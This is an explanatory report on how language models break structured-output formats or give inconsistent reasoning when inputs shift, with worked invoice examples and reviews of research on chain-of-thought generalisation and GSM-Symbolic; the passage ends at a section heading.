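# How language model outputs break format and contradict themselves when inputs shift, and what prevents it

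## What structured outputs and distribution shift are

A structured output is an answer from a language model that follows a fixed format so that another program can read it. Businesses use them to copy figures from documents into databases, sort incoming mail and pass instructions between programs. If an answer breaks the format, the receiving program rejects it or stops. An answer can also follow the format but contain the wrong content. Developers test for both problems before release, but their tests cover only the inputs they thought of. Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on.

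### How a model writes an answer

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes the probability of token wₙ given every token before it as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms. According to course notes from Calvin University, most language models, including GPT and Claude, generate text from left to right in this way.

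A language model generates a data record by the same procedure as a poem. A closing brace appears where it should only if the model gives it a high probability and the software picks it. Small risks add up over a long record. If each token in a 200-token record independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the format, about 18 percent of records would break. In practice, the risk varies from token to token. The first token matters a lot because it determines whether the answer opens with the record or with a polite sentence introducing it.

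### JSON objects and schemas

The usual format for such records is JSON. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, maintains the standard for it, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*. It defines a value as a string, a number, a boolean (true or false), null, an array or an object, and an object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs.

Take a company that uses a language model to read its suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, the extractor returns one object:

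```json
{
  "explanation": "The supplier requests payment by 30 June.",
  "label": "payment",
  "total": 980.00
}
```

An accounting program looks up `label` and `total` by name and books the amount. It expects a number under `total`, and a phrase like "roughly 980 euros" is useless to it. The developers therefore write a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits an output must satisfy. JSON Schema is a common language for this:

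```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200},
    "label": {"enum": ["payment", "refund"]},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "label", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema requires all three fields, allows no others, limits the explanation to 200 characters and permits two labels. A validator is a program that compares an object with a schema and accepts or rejects it. *JSON Schema*, a draft specification for the IETF (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), says that a validator may consider only the schema and the object. Checking against outside data is beyond the specification's scope, so the validator in the example does not check the object against the invoice.

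Text can be valid JSON without satisfying a schema. For example, the object `{"amount": 980}` is valid JSON but violates the extractor's schema in several ways. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, distinguishes an older "JSON mode", which ensures only that the text parses, from a newer feature that makes the answer follow a given schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, even careful prompting can produce invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types without such enforcement.

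### One credit note, four outputs

The company tested its extractor on English invoices. Then a German supplier sends a credit note, which returns money to the customer, with the total "1.234,50". Germans write a point between thousands and a comma before the cents, so the amount is €1,234.50. The correct object has the label `refund` and the total `1234.50`. Here are four other outputs the extractor might return.

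| Output | Passes the schema? | Agrees with the credit note? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct object inside a markdown fence | No | Yes |
| `"total": "1.234,50"`, a string | No | Yes |
| `"total": 1.2345` | Yes | No |
| An explanation that says "refund", with `"label": "payment"` | Yes | No |

A markdown fence is a line of three backticks before and after a block of code, which chat windows use to format the code for display. A program written to parse bare JSON fails at the first backtick. The total written as a string fails later, at the validator, because the schema requires a number. Both are schema deviations, meaning any way an output fails its schema, from extra text around the object to an explanation of 201 characters. A person could recover the right information from either output in seconds, but careless repair can lose it. For example, JavaScript's `parseFloat` function, applied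 to the string "1.234,50", stops at the comma and returns 1.234.

The total of 1.2345 arises when the model drops the comma and treats the point as a decimal point. It is a valid but wrong output. JSON Schema (2020), a widely used version of the language, allows numbers with any number of decimal places, so the validator accepts the total and the ledger records a credit of about one euro. Setting the keyword `multipleOf` to 0.01 would reject 1.2345 but still accept 1.23 and 123450, which are just as wrong.

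OpenAI warns developers that schema-conforming answers "can still contain mistakes". It notes that when the input is unrelated to the schema, the model still tries to fill the fields and may invent values. For example, an extractor could return a total for a delivery note that lists no prices, because the schema requires a total and doesn't allow the field to be empty.

The object whose explanation supports "refund" but whose label is "payment" contradicts itself. Reasoning inconsistency means either that the written steps do not support the answer, as here, or that answers change between equivalent inputs or repeated runs. Such a contradiction is possible because the model generates its output one token at a time. OpenAI's models write fields in schema order, so the explanation comes first and presumably makes the matching label more likely. But the model still samples the label from a probability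 distribution, and the schema does not require the two fields to agree.

This output is also valid but wrong, because the label is false. An extractor could be wrong but consistent if it returned 1.2345 on every run, with an explanation to match. One that returned 1234.50 on Monday and 1.2345 on Tuesday would be inconsistent, though neither object would reveal it alone. Comparing runs, or one field with another, can reveal an inconsistency without access to the right answer, but finding a consistent error requires that access.

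### Distribution shift

A standard text on the subject, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), offers the example of a spam filter that took years to build, by which time the spam had changed. Textbook methods assume that the data in training and in use follow the same distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, put the failure of that assumption formally. Let x be an input and y the correct output. Dataset shift occurs when

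P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y),

where the "test" stage means the environment in which the system will work. Software teams use the word for trials before release, and the difference is easy to trip over. For the extractor, x is everything the model receives (instructions, schema, document) and y is the correct object.

The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), and either factor can change. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. In concept shift, P(x) stays the same but the correct answers change, as they would if the company decided to count credit notes as payments after all. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also describe prior probability shift, a change in how common each class is, as in a month with an unusual number of refunds.

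Whether a shift is covariate shift, where only the inputs change, or one where the correct answer for the same input also seems to change depends on how much of the input one counts. The characters "1.234" mean a little over one in an English document and over a thousand in a German one. The rest of the page resolves the ambiguity because its language shows which convention applies. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Adding an indicator of the domain to the input turns the problem into covariate shift. An extractor that receives only the cropped total therefore lacks the context it needs to read the number.

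The formal classes do not specify what a change in x looks like in practice. The mildest kind is new wording, as when a supplier writes "credit memo" instead of "credit note" or a colleague rephrases the instructions without changing the task. A different language is a severe case of new wording. A new subject domain changes what the documents are about, as when an extractor tested on documents about office supplies receives hospital bills. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition and use it broadly for collections of text that differ in topic or style.

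Problems can also become longer or harder. A forty-page invoice with partial deliveries and a discount to subtract takes more steps to process than a one-page bill, even if every word on it is familiar. Unfamiliar schemas are a shift specific to structured output. The schema is part of the input, so a customer who renames `total` to `amt_gross_2` changes the input x without changing the document. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as a way of giving the model instructions, and OpenAI advises developers to name keys "clearly and intuitively". The German credit note combines several of these changes, so it is a realistic example, but any failure on it is hard to explain.

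### When the model changes instead

Failures can rise because the inputs shifted or because the model changed. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the deployed model gives output y to input x. Distribution shift changes the input distribution P but not q. When the provider updates the model, q changes, so failures can rise even if the invoices look the same as before.

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems and asked for only the code. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in markdown fences, which made most answers fail when executed directly, even though the code itself had become more correct.

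Providers do not always announce such changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see, without corresponding public disclosure. It can come from new weights, a revised system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), a new safety filter or a different rule for routing requests. A model's public name does not reliably show these changes. The name `deepseek-chat`, for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Such a name is an alias, which points to whatever version the provider currently recommends, whereas a snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version. Only two of the nine providers examined in the paper publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to.

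Outside monitoring suggests that undisclosed changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests, over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with publicly released weights, where users might have expected more stability. The changes remain suspected because two providers that the researchers contacted would not share details.

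A developer can separate the two causes by keeping a set of old invoices and running them again. If documents that used to work now fail, the model or something around it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes similar automatic gates, which block an update that falls short of set standards. The developer also needs a baseline for how often answers differ when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent from the GPT study of 2023, for the same version asked again.

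### Why the shift is hard to measure

The company knows how the credit note differs from its test set, which contained no German text and no credit notes. It doesn't know how the note differs from the model's training data, which may have included many German credit notes or hardly any. A document that is new to the developers may therefore resemble many that the model was trained on.

Most providers do not disclose this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and lists training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half even though they publish their models' weights.

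An outsider also can't easily infer the training data from the model's behavior. A model may predict a text well because it saw that text in training, or because the text resembles others that it saw. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases and notes that their scores can overlap. As a result, some studies assume that their test data differ from the training data without anyone having verified it, sometimes because nobody outside the provider can. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift".

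Researchers can know which inputs are new to a model if they train a small one on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so any typo in a test input is new to the model. But such a model is very different from the large commercial models that companies use. With those, researchers can still run a more modest experiment by giving the extractor the same credit note in English, with the total "1,234.50", and comparing failure rates. A difference would show that the change of language and notation matters, but not that the model had seen too little German.

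### Where a remedy can act

Developers can use the prompt to describe the format, assign the model a role or give worked examples, which makes a good answer more likely but doesn't enforce anything. During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. A program can then check the finished object against the schema, apply further rules to its values and send any error back to the model for another attempt.

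These measures can be combined. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026), a study of heart examination reports, tried prompts with three example reports, constrained generation, and pattern checks. In one variant, the researchers also discarded values outside the known range for the measurement. A similar range check might stop a total of 1.2345 on the credit note, if the company knew that this supplier never deals in such small sums. Constrained decoding would not, because it guarantees structure but not sound content, as *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Test results also depend on which measures are used. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats measured behavior as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation together, so a failure rate recorded for one combination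 may not carry over when a developer replaces any part of it.

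## Theory and models trained from scratch: reasoning away from the training data

Researchers can know exactly which inputs are new to a model if they train it themselves on data they generate. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. They conclude that these steps reproduce patterns from the training data, and that the apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that fails when inputs move away from those patterns. On this account, a model that had seen many German numbers and many credit notes could still fail on the German credit note if it had never seen the two together.

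### A limit on the error

The paper's main theorem gives an upper limit on a model's error under distribution shift. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. R_test is the expected loss on inputs from the test distribution, R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest loss a single answer can incur. The guarantee may fail with probability δ. Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions. The proof uses total variation distance, which for two distributions P and Q is

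TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where the sum runs over every possible pair z of an input and its correct output. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

Suppose a company trains a small extractor on 10,000 English invoices, and the extractor misreads 2 percent of them. Each misread invoice counts as a loss of 1, so B = 1, and δ is 0.05. German documents later make up a tenth of the mail, so Δ = 0.1. The limit is 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.012, or about 23 percent. If the extractor misread every German document and still misread 2 percent of the English ones, its error would be only about 12 percent. The limit is loose partly because of the factor 2, which is unnecessary when the loss lies between 0 and B.

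An upper limit on the error does not imply that the error must rise. If all the mail were German, Δ would be 1 and the limit would be 2.03. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an extractor could misread every document or none and still satisfy the limit. A short program that converts German numbers by rule makes no mistakes at any distance from the English invoices.

The paper's own experiments have the same problem. In the tests of new combinations, letters and lengths, no test query appears in the training data, so Δ is 1 and the theorem does not predict whether the model will fail. Zhao and colleagues replace Δ with scores they define for how unfamiliar a task, length or format is. These scores can separate mild shifts from severe ones, but the proof covers only total variation distance, and nothing ensures that a score is at least as large as that distance.

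The last term of the bound allows for luck in drawing the training sample. The proof in Appendix C.4 treats the losses on the n examples as independent draws and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. This is valid for a model fixed before the examples are drawn, but training fits the model to them. A model that memorized the answers for 10,000 random four-letter strings and got all others wrong would have zero training loss, so with no distribution shift the formula would limit its error to 1.2 percent. But there are 456,976 such strings, so its true error would be about 98 percent. The proof could account for the model's dependence on the examples by measuring the loss on a fresh sample from the training distribution or by adding a term for how flexible the class of models is.

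In another of the paper's theorems, the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially once a task's novelty passes a threshold. The exponential form follows from the assumption that each unfamiliar letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one. The threshold in the proof is ln π₀/κ, where π₀ is the success rate on familiar tasks and κ is a positive constant. Since π₀ is at most 1, the threshold is never above zero, so it does not mark a point where performance breaks down. For length, the paper describes its error curve as a modeling choice motivated by the data. Support for the paper's account therefore has to come from its experiments.

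### The DataAlchemy experiments

DataAlchemy is an environment for training language models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation rotates every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N. Another moves the first letter to the end of the string. A typical query gives a string and two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. A program can check both, and the researchers know every combination in the training data.

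Here are the four possible combinations, applied to ABCD:

| Operations, in order | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, shift | NOPQ | OPQN |
| Shift, rotate | BCDA | OPQN |
| Rotate, rotate | NOPQ | ABCD |
| Shift, shift | BCDA | CDAB |

Rotating and then shifting gives the same answer as shifting and then rotating, though the intermediate strings differ. The order doesn't affect the answer because rotation applies the same way at every position and shifting applies the same way to every letter.

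When the test combinations matched those in training, the models wrote the whole chain correctly every time. The share of fully correct chains fell to 0.01 percent when the researchers trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, and to zero when the test included an operation absent from training. Exact match is a strict measure because one wrong letter fails the whole chain. Edit distance, which measures how much of the text would need to change, rose more gradually as the shift grew, from 0.13 for new combinations to 0.30 for entirely new operations.

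### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

When the training data contained every combination except two shifts, the models got the intermediate step right on 100 percent of the test queries but the answer right on only 0.01 percent. Given ABCD and two shifts, such a model correctly writes BCDA as the intermediate step. In training, however, a rotation always followed a first shift. If the model follows that pattern, it answers OPQN instead of CDAB.

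Zhao and colleagues attribute the few correct answers to coincidence. For the string ANAN, two shifts happen to give the same answer as a shift and a rotation. In any string where the two answers agree, the first letter determines the other three, so only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property. That is 0.006 percent, which rounds to the reported 0.01 percent and supports their explanation.

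The opposite result appeared when models trained only on rotating and then shifting had to shift and then rotate. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. For ABCD, such a model writes NOPQ instead of BCDA as the intermediate step and still arrives at OPQN, so someone who graded only the answers would think it had learned the new order.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers added an operation that reverses the string. Shifting ABCD and then reversing it gives ADCB, while reversing and then shifting gives CBAD. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got no steps and no answers right.

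Both mismatches are reasoning inconsistencies, like the extractor's output in which the explanation supports "refund" but the label is "payment". A reviewer would need to check both the intermediate step and the answer to catch both errors, because CDAB is a wrong answer and NOPQ is a wrong intermediate step.

However, the design of the test makes some of these failures hard to avoid. The training data never include one shift followed by another, so a model can ignore the second instruction whenever the first is a shift and still score perfectly in training. The general rule, "do what the second instruction says", and the narrow rule, "after a shift, rotate", therefore fit the training data equally well. The experiment shows that the models learned a narrow rule when both rules fit, but not that they would do so with more varied training data, where the narrow rule would produce errors.

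### New letters, lengths and query formats

Changes to the letters were just as damaging. In one test, models trained only on strings of the letters A to M were tested on strings of N to Z, and the share of correct chains fell from 100 percent to zero. Given NNNQ and told to shift first, a model wrote AACE instead of NNQN, using letters from the half of the alphabet it had trained on. New orderings of familiar letters also reduced the score to zero.

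Models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the queries with two, three, five or six letters. One model had to rotate and shift IGLLQ and answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, giving four letters as in training. Results improved when the researchers grouped the training text and cut it into segments of varied length. Models trained on two operations also failed on queries with one or three, and sometimes added a second step to a one-step problem.

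The format tests randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the query. Insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters and operations mattered much more than changes to the rest of the prompt. These results are hard to interpret because replacing a letter with noise can remove information the answer depends on. "Format" here means the form of the query, and the experiments did not test whether a model could still produce a valid JSON object.

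Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models, or continued training them on a small amount of new data, and the models quickly learned the unfamiliar combination from examples amounting to a share of about 0.00015. Counting those examples as training data lowers Δ only from 1 to 0.99985, so the bound barely changes while the accuracy rises steeply. The researchers call fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar inputs. The speed of learning also suggests that the models had already learned most of what the new combination required. For the invoice company, a few German credit notes in the training data might fix that type of document, but the next unfamiliar type could still fail.

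### Objections about size and task

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, is too small to support conclusions about reasoning. The criticized paper partly answers this objection, because its models trained from scratch range from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, in two architectures, and show the same pattern. Larger models learned the training combinations faster but also failed on unfamiliar ones.

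The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter puzzles and then tested them. The table gives the percentage of fully correct chains.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Operations partly or entirely new | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps after training on two | 0 | 0.26 |
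| Noise in 5 percent of the query | 32.30 | 9.96 |

Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures are not an artifact of small models or artificial training. But they fine-tuned the models for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats, all in one narrow format. Such training can make a model reproduce the format even on problems it could otherwise have solved. The table therefore doesn't show what the models could do before fine-tuning. Experiments that vary only the input to an unchanged pretrained model test this more directly.

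Goedecke also argues that the puzzles involve computation but no reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has taken a wrong turn. Reasoning models often do both, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". This is a good argument against applying the results to open-ended problem solving, but it matters less for structured output. Converting "1.234,50" to 1234.50 is also computation by a fixed rule, and a model that reverts to the English rule for commas and periods gets it wrong.

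Finally, the post objects that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner that does not exist. People also rely on templates and do worse outside their fields. That weakens the claim that chain of thought isn't "genuine" reasoning, but a developer still needs to know when the extractor will fail.

### When familiar steps combine

Other theoretical work reaches more favorable conclusions by treating each step separately. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a task with T steps whose combination never appears in training, though each kind of step does. They prove that

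R_task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where R_task is the expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i, k is the number of tokens per step and B is the largest loss on one token. With five tokens per step and B = 4 log 2, the factor is 20. Nine steps with a loss of 0.001 each then give a limit of 0.18, on a scale that runs to about 2.8.

This is also an upper limit, but a low one guarantees good performance. Zhao and colleagues compare whole queries, so they would count a query to shift twice as entirely new. Compared step by step, the same query consists of two familiar shifts, although the model must still have learned the shift as a step it can reuse. The bound of Liang and colleagues adds a penalty for each step that differs from those in training, so both accounts imply that new operations are risky. The finite-sample version of their bound also includes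 the term for the flexibility of the model class that is missing from Appendix C.4.

The researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, with five operations on strings from a six-symbol alphabet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | 3 steps, with chain of thought | 9 steps, with chain of thought | 9 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 91.8 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
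| Three-step chains | 99.3 | 79.3 | 5.1 |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100 | 90.4 | 5.7 |

In another test, one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a longer chain. The models still solved between 67 and 87 percent of nine-step problems, depending on the operation, whereas Qwen3-14B scored 0.01 percent on the DataAlchemy puzzles. The studies differ in several ways, but the more varied training data are a plausible explanation for the gap. Training on five operations in chains of three and five steps makes it hard for a model to keep relying on a narrow rule such as "after a shift, rotate".

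The table also shows the limits of training on single steps. A model trained this way reached 91.8 percent accuracy on three-step problems but only 22.3 percent on nine-step problems. If its errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, it would have reached about 77 percent on nine, so later steps evidently went wrong more often than early ones. Accuracy also depends on what the model writes at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4 to 67.6 percent.

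How far a learned procedure extends also depends on the problem. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as it tracks an object's state through a series of actions. If exactly one action leads from each state to any other, as with turning a six-position dial, training on short problems provably extends to much longer ones. If many actions lead from one state to the same next state, as with shuffles that move a given card to the same place, the model can handle only a fixed multiple of the training length. The alternative actions interfere with the mechanism that retrieves the relevant part of the text. Repeatedly training the model on its own solutions can double the length it handles each round.

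These more optimistic results still depend on the training data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyze reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Their task is to find the end of a chain of linked points. They prove that a simplified transformer, rewarded only for the final answer, learns to follow the links one at a time and can then follow longer chains than it trained on. This works only if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without enough of these, learning becomes infeasible as chains grow longer.

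Reinforcement learning sometimes helps language models combine familiar skills in new ways. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69 percent accuracy, but the models struggled with problems that needed two skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects, and success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70 percent. The paper suggests that merging parts of a program is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with more numbers and new solution structures, though one lopsided structure stayed difficult.

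Whether models learn to combine steps often depends on whether their training included examples of combined steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts if earlier training had included two-part problems, but not if that training had covered only the separate parts. The paper notes, however, that an earlier study taught models to combine skills without such examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used four-step string puzzles much like those in DataAlchemy. Accuracy stayed below 3 percent with reinforcement learning alone. Training first on combined examples brought it to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent.

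Entirely new skills remain harder. Models in *RL Grokking Recipe* still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, as did models in *OMEGA* on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on sorting numbers into a tree transferred weakly to sorting points in space, which requires an additional operation. These results support Zhao and colleagues on unfamiliar operations but contradict their broader claim that chain of thought cannot handle new combinations of familiar ones.

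### Mathematical proofs in 2026

The strongest evidence that language models do more than replicate patterns comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

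No training set could have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the model to copy, and a model that failed whenever familiar steps appeared in a new order would be of little use in finding one. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, but it is still hard to explain if chain of thought can only repeat patterns from training.

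A weaker version of the account remains plausible, in which errors become more common as inputs become less familiar. A proof search can tolerate many errors, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps and the search can continue until one attempt succeeds. The invoice extractor usually makes one attempt at each document, and its schema validator accepts a total of 1.2345 even when the correct total is 1234.50.

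## Experiments on pretrained models: reasoning when the input changes

Unlike the DataAlchemy researchers, those who study commercial models don't know the training data, so they start from questions the model can usually answer. They change each question in a way that shouldn't affect its correct answer or difficulty, then compare the model's answers to the two versions. The model stays the same, so a clear fall in accuracy is probably due to the change in the input.

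Few changes to an input shift only its distribution. Rewording an invoice does this, because the work stays the same. Adding a second discount also makes the task harder, so an error may have nothing to do with unfamiliar input. Adding a paragraph about the supplier's summer opening hours creates a distraction that the extraction model has to ignore.

### Why average accuracy can hide inconsistency

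Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a reworded copy of each, and gets 90 right both times. The answers might break down like this:

| | Right on the reworded version | Wrong on the reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 82 | 8 |
| Wrong on the original | 8 | 2 |

Average accuracy is 90 percent on both versions, so it shows no effect from the rewording. But the model got 8 of the 100 items right only in the original wording and another 8 right only in the new one. If these were invoices, whether the company booked those 16 correctly would depend on how the supplier phrased them.

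Some of these flips would happen even without the rewording, so a careful study also runs the original questions twice. If 7 answers in 100 flip between identical runs, the rewording accounts for only about 9 of the 16 flips.

### McNemar's test

When more answers flip one way than the other, accuracy changes, and researchers need to know whether chance could explain it. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this in 1947. It ignores every item with the same result on both versions. Let b be the number of items the model gets right only in the original version, and c the number it gets right only in the changed version. If the change has no effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. With many flips, researchers can use the approximation

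χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

which exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time if the change has no effect.

In the table, b and c are both 8, so χ² is 0 and McNemar's test correctly shows no change in accuracy. But the result, like an average, does not reveal the 16 inconsistent items, so a study that reports the test should also report the flip rate, which is 16 percent here.

Suppose that 10 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 90 to 82 percent. Twelve coin tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly about 3.9 percent of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5 percent. A standard test that treats the two sets of 100 answers as unrelated gives about 10 percent, so it misses the effect. Pairing the answers by question helps because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

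The test assumes the pairs are independent. Fifty rewordings of one question are not fifty independent pairs, because a model that can't solve the question will probably get most of them wrong. This problem is at the center of a dispute about the best-known experiment of this kind.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school math problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above ten dollars, and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

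| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names in a question lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. One possible reason for the drop is that the models' training data included the original GSM8K questions. The extra conditions made the questions harder, and accuracy fell most for the weaker models. o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), still performed well with the added conditions.

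The irrelevant clauses lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, usually didn't help.

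Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Some of the clauses they added to questions are poor evidence for this. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. People rarely attach a condition to a question unless it matters, so a careful person might also subtract the donated items. The kiwi question is a better test because small kiwis clearly still count as kiwis.

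### The dispute over statistics

To test whether the new names and numbers lowered accuracy, Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100 and compared the 50 scores with the score on the original questions. They treated the original score as exact, but a score of 87 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so part of an eight-point gap could be due to chance. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique.

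Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a method that takes the repeated questions into account. For each model they fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βV + u_q,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u_q measures how easy question q is for that model. The effect of the variants is β. Like McNemar's test, this compares versions of the same question, but it allows for fifty variants of each. The researchers then redrew the 100 questions at random 2,000 times, always keeping the versions of a question together, to see how much β depended on the choice of questions. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

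They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, so the change in numbers raised the difficulty as well as shifting the distribution. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, so a question with 16 and 250 scores 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Once they included this score in the equation, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, it was not significant under any of the other four prompt formats they tried.

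This weakens the claim that new names and numbers expose a general failure to reason. It doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original questions. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. The models they tested all have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the models in both studies are now out of date.

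### Newer models on reworded math problems

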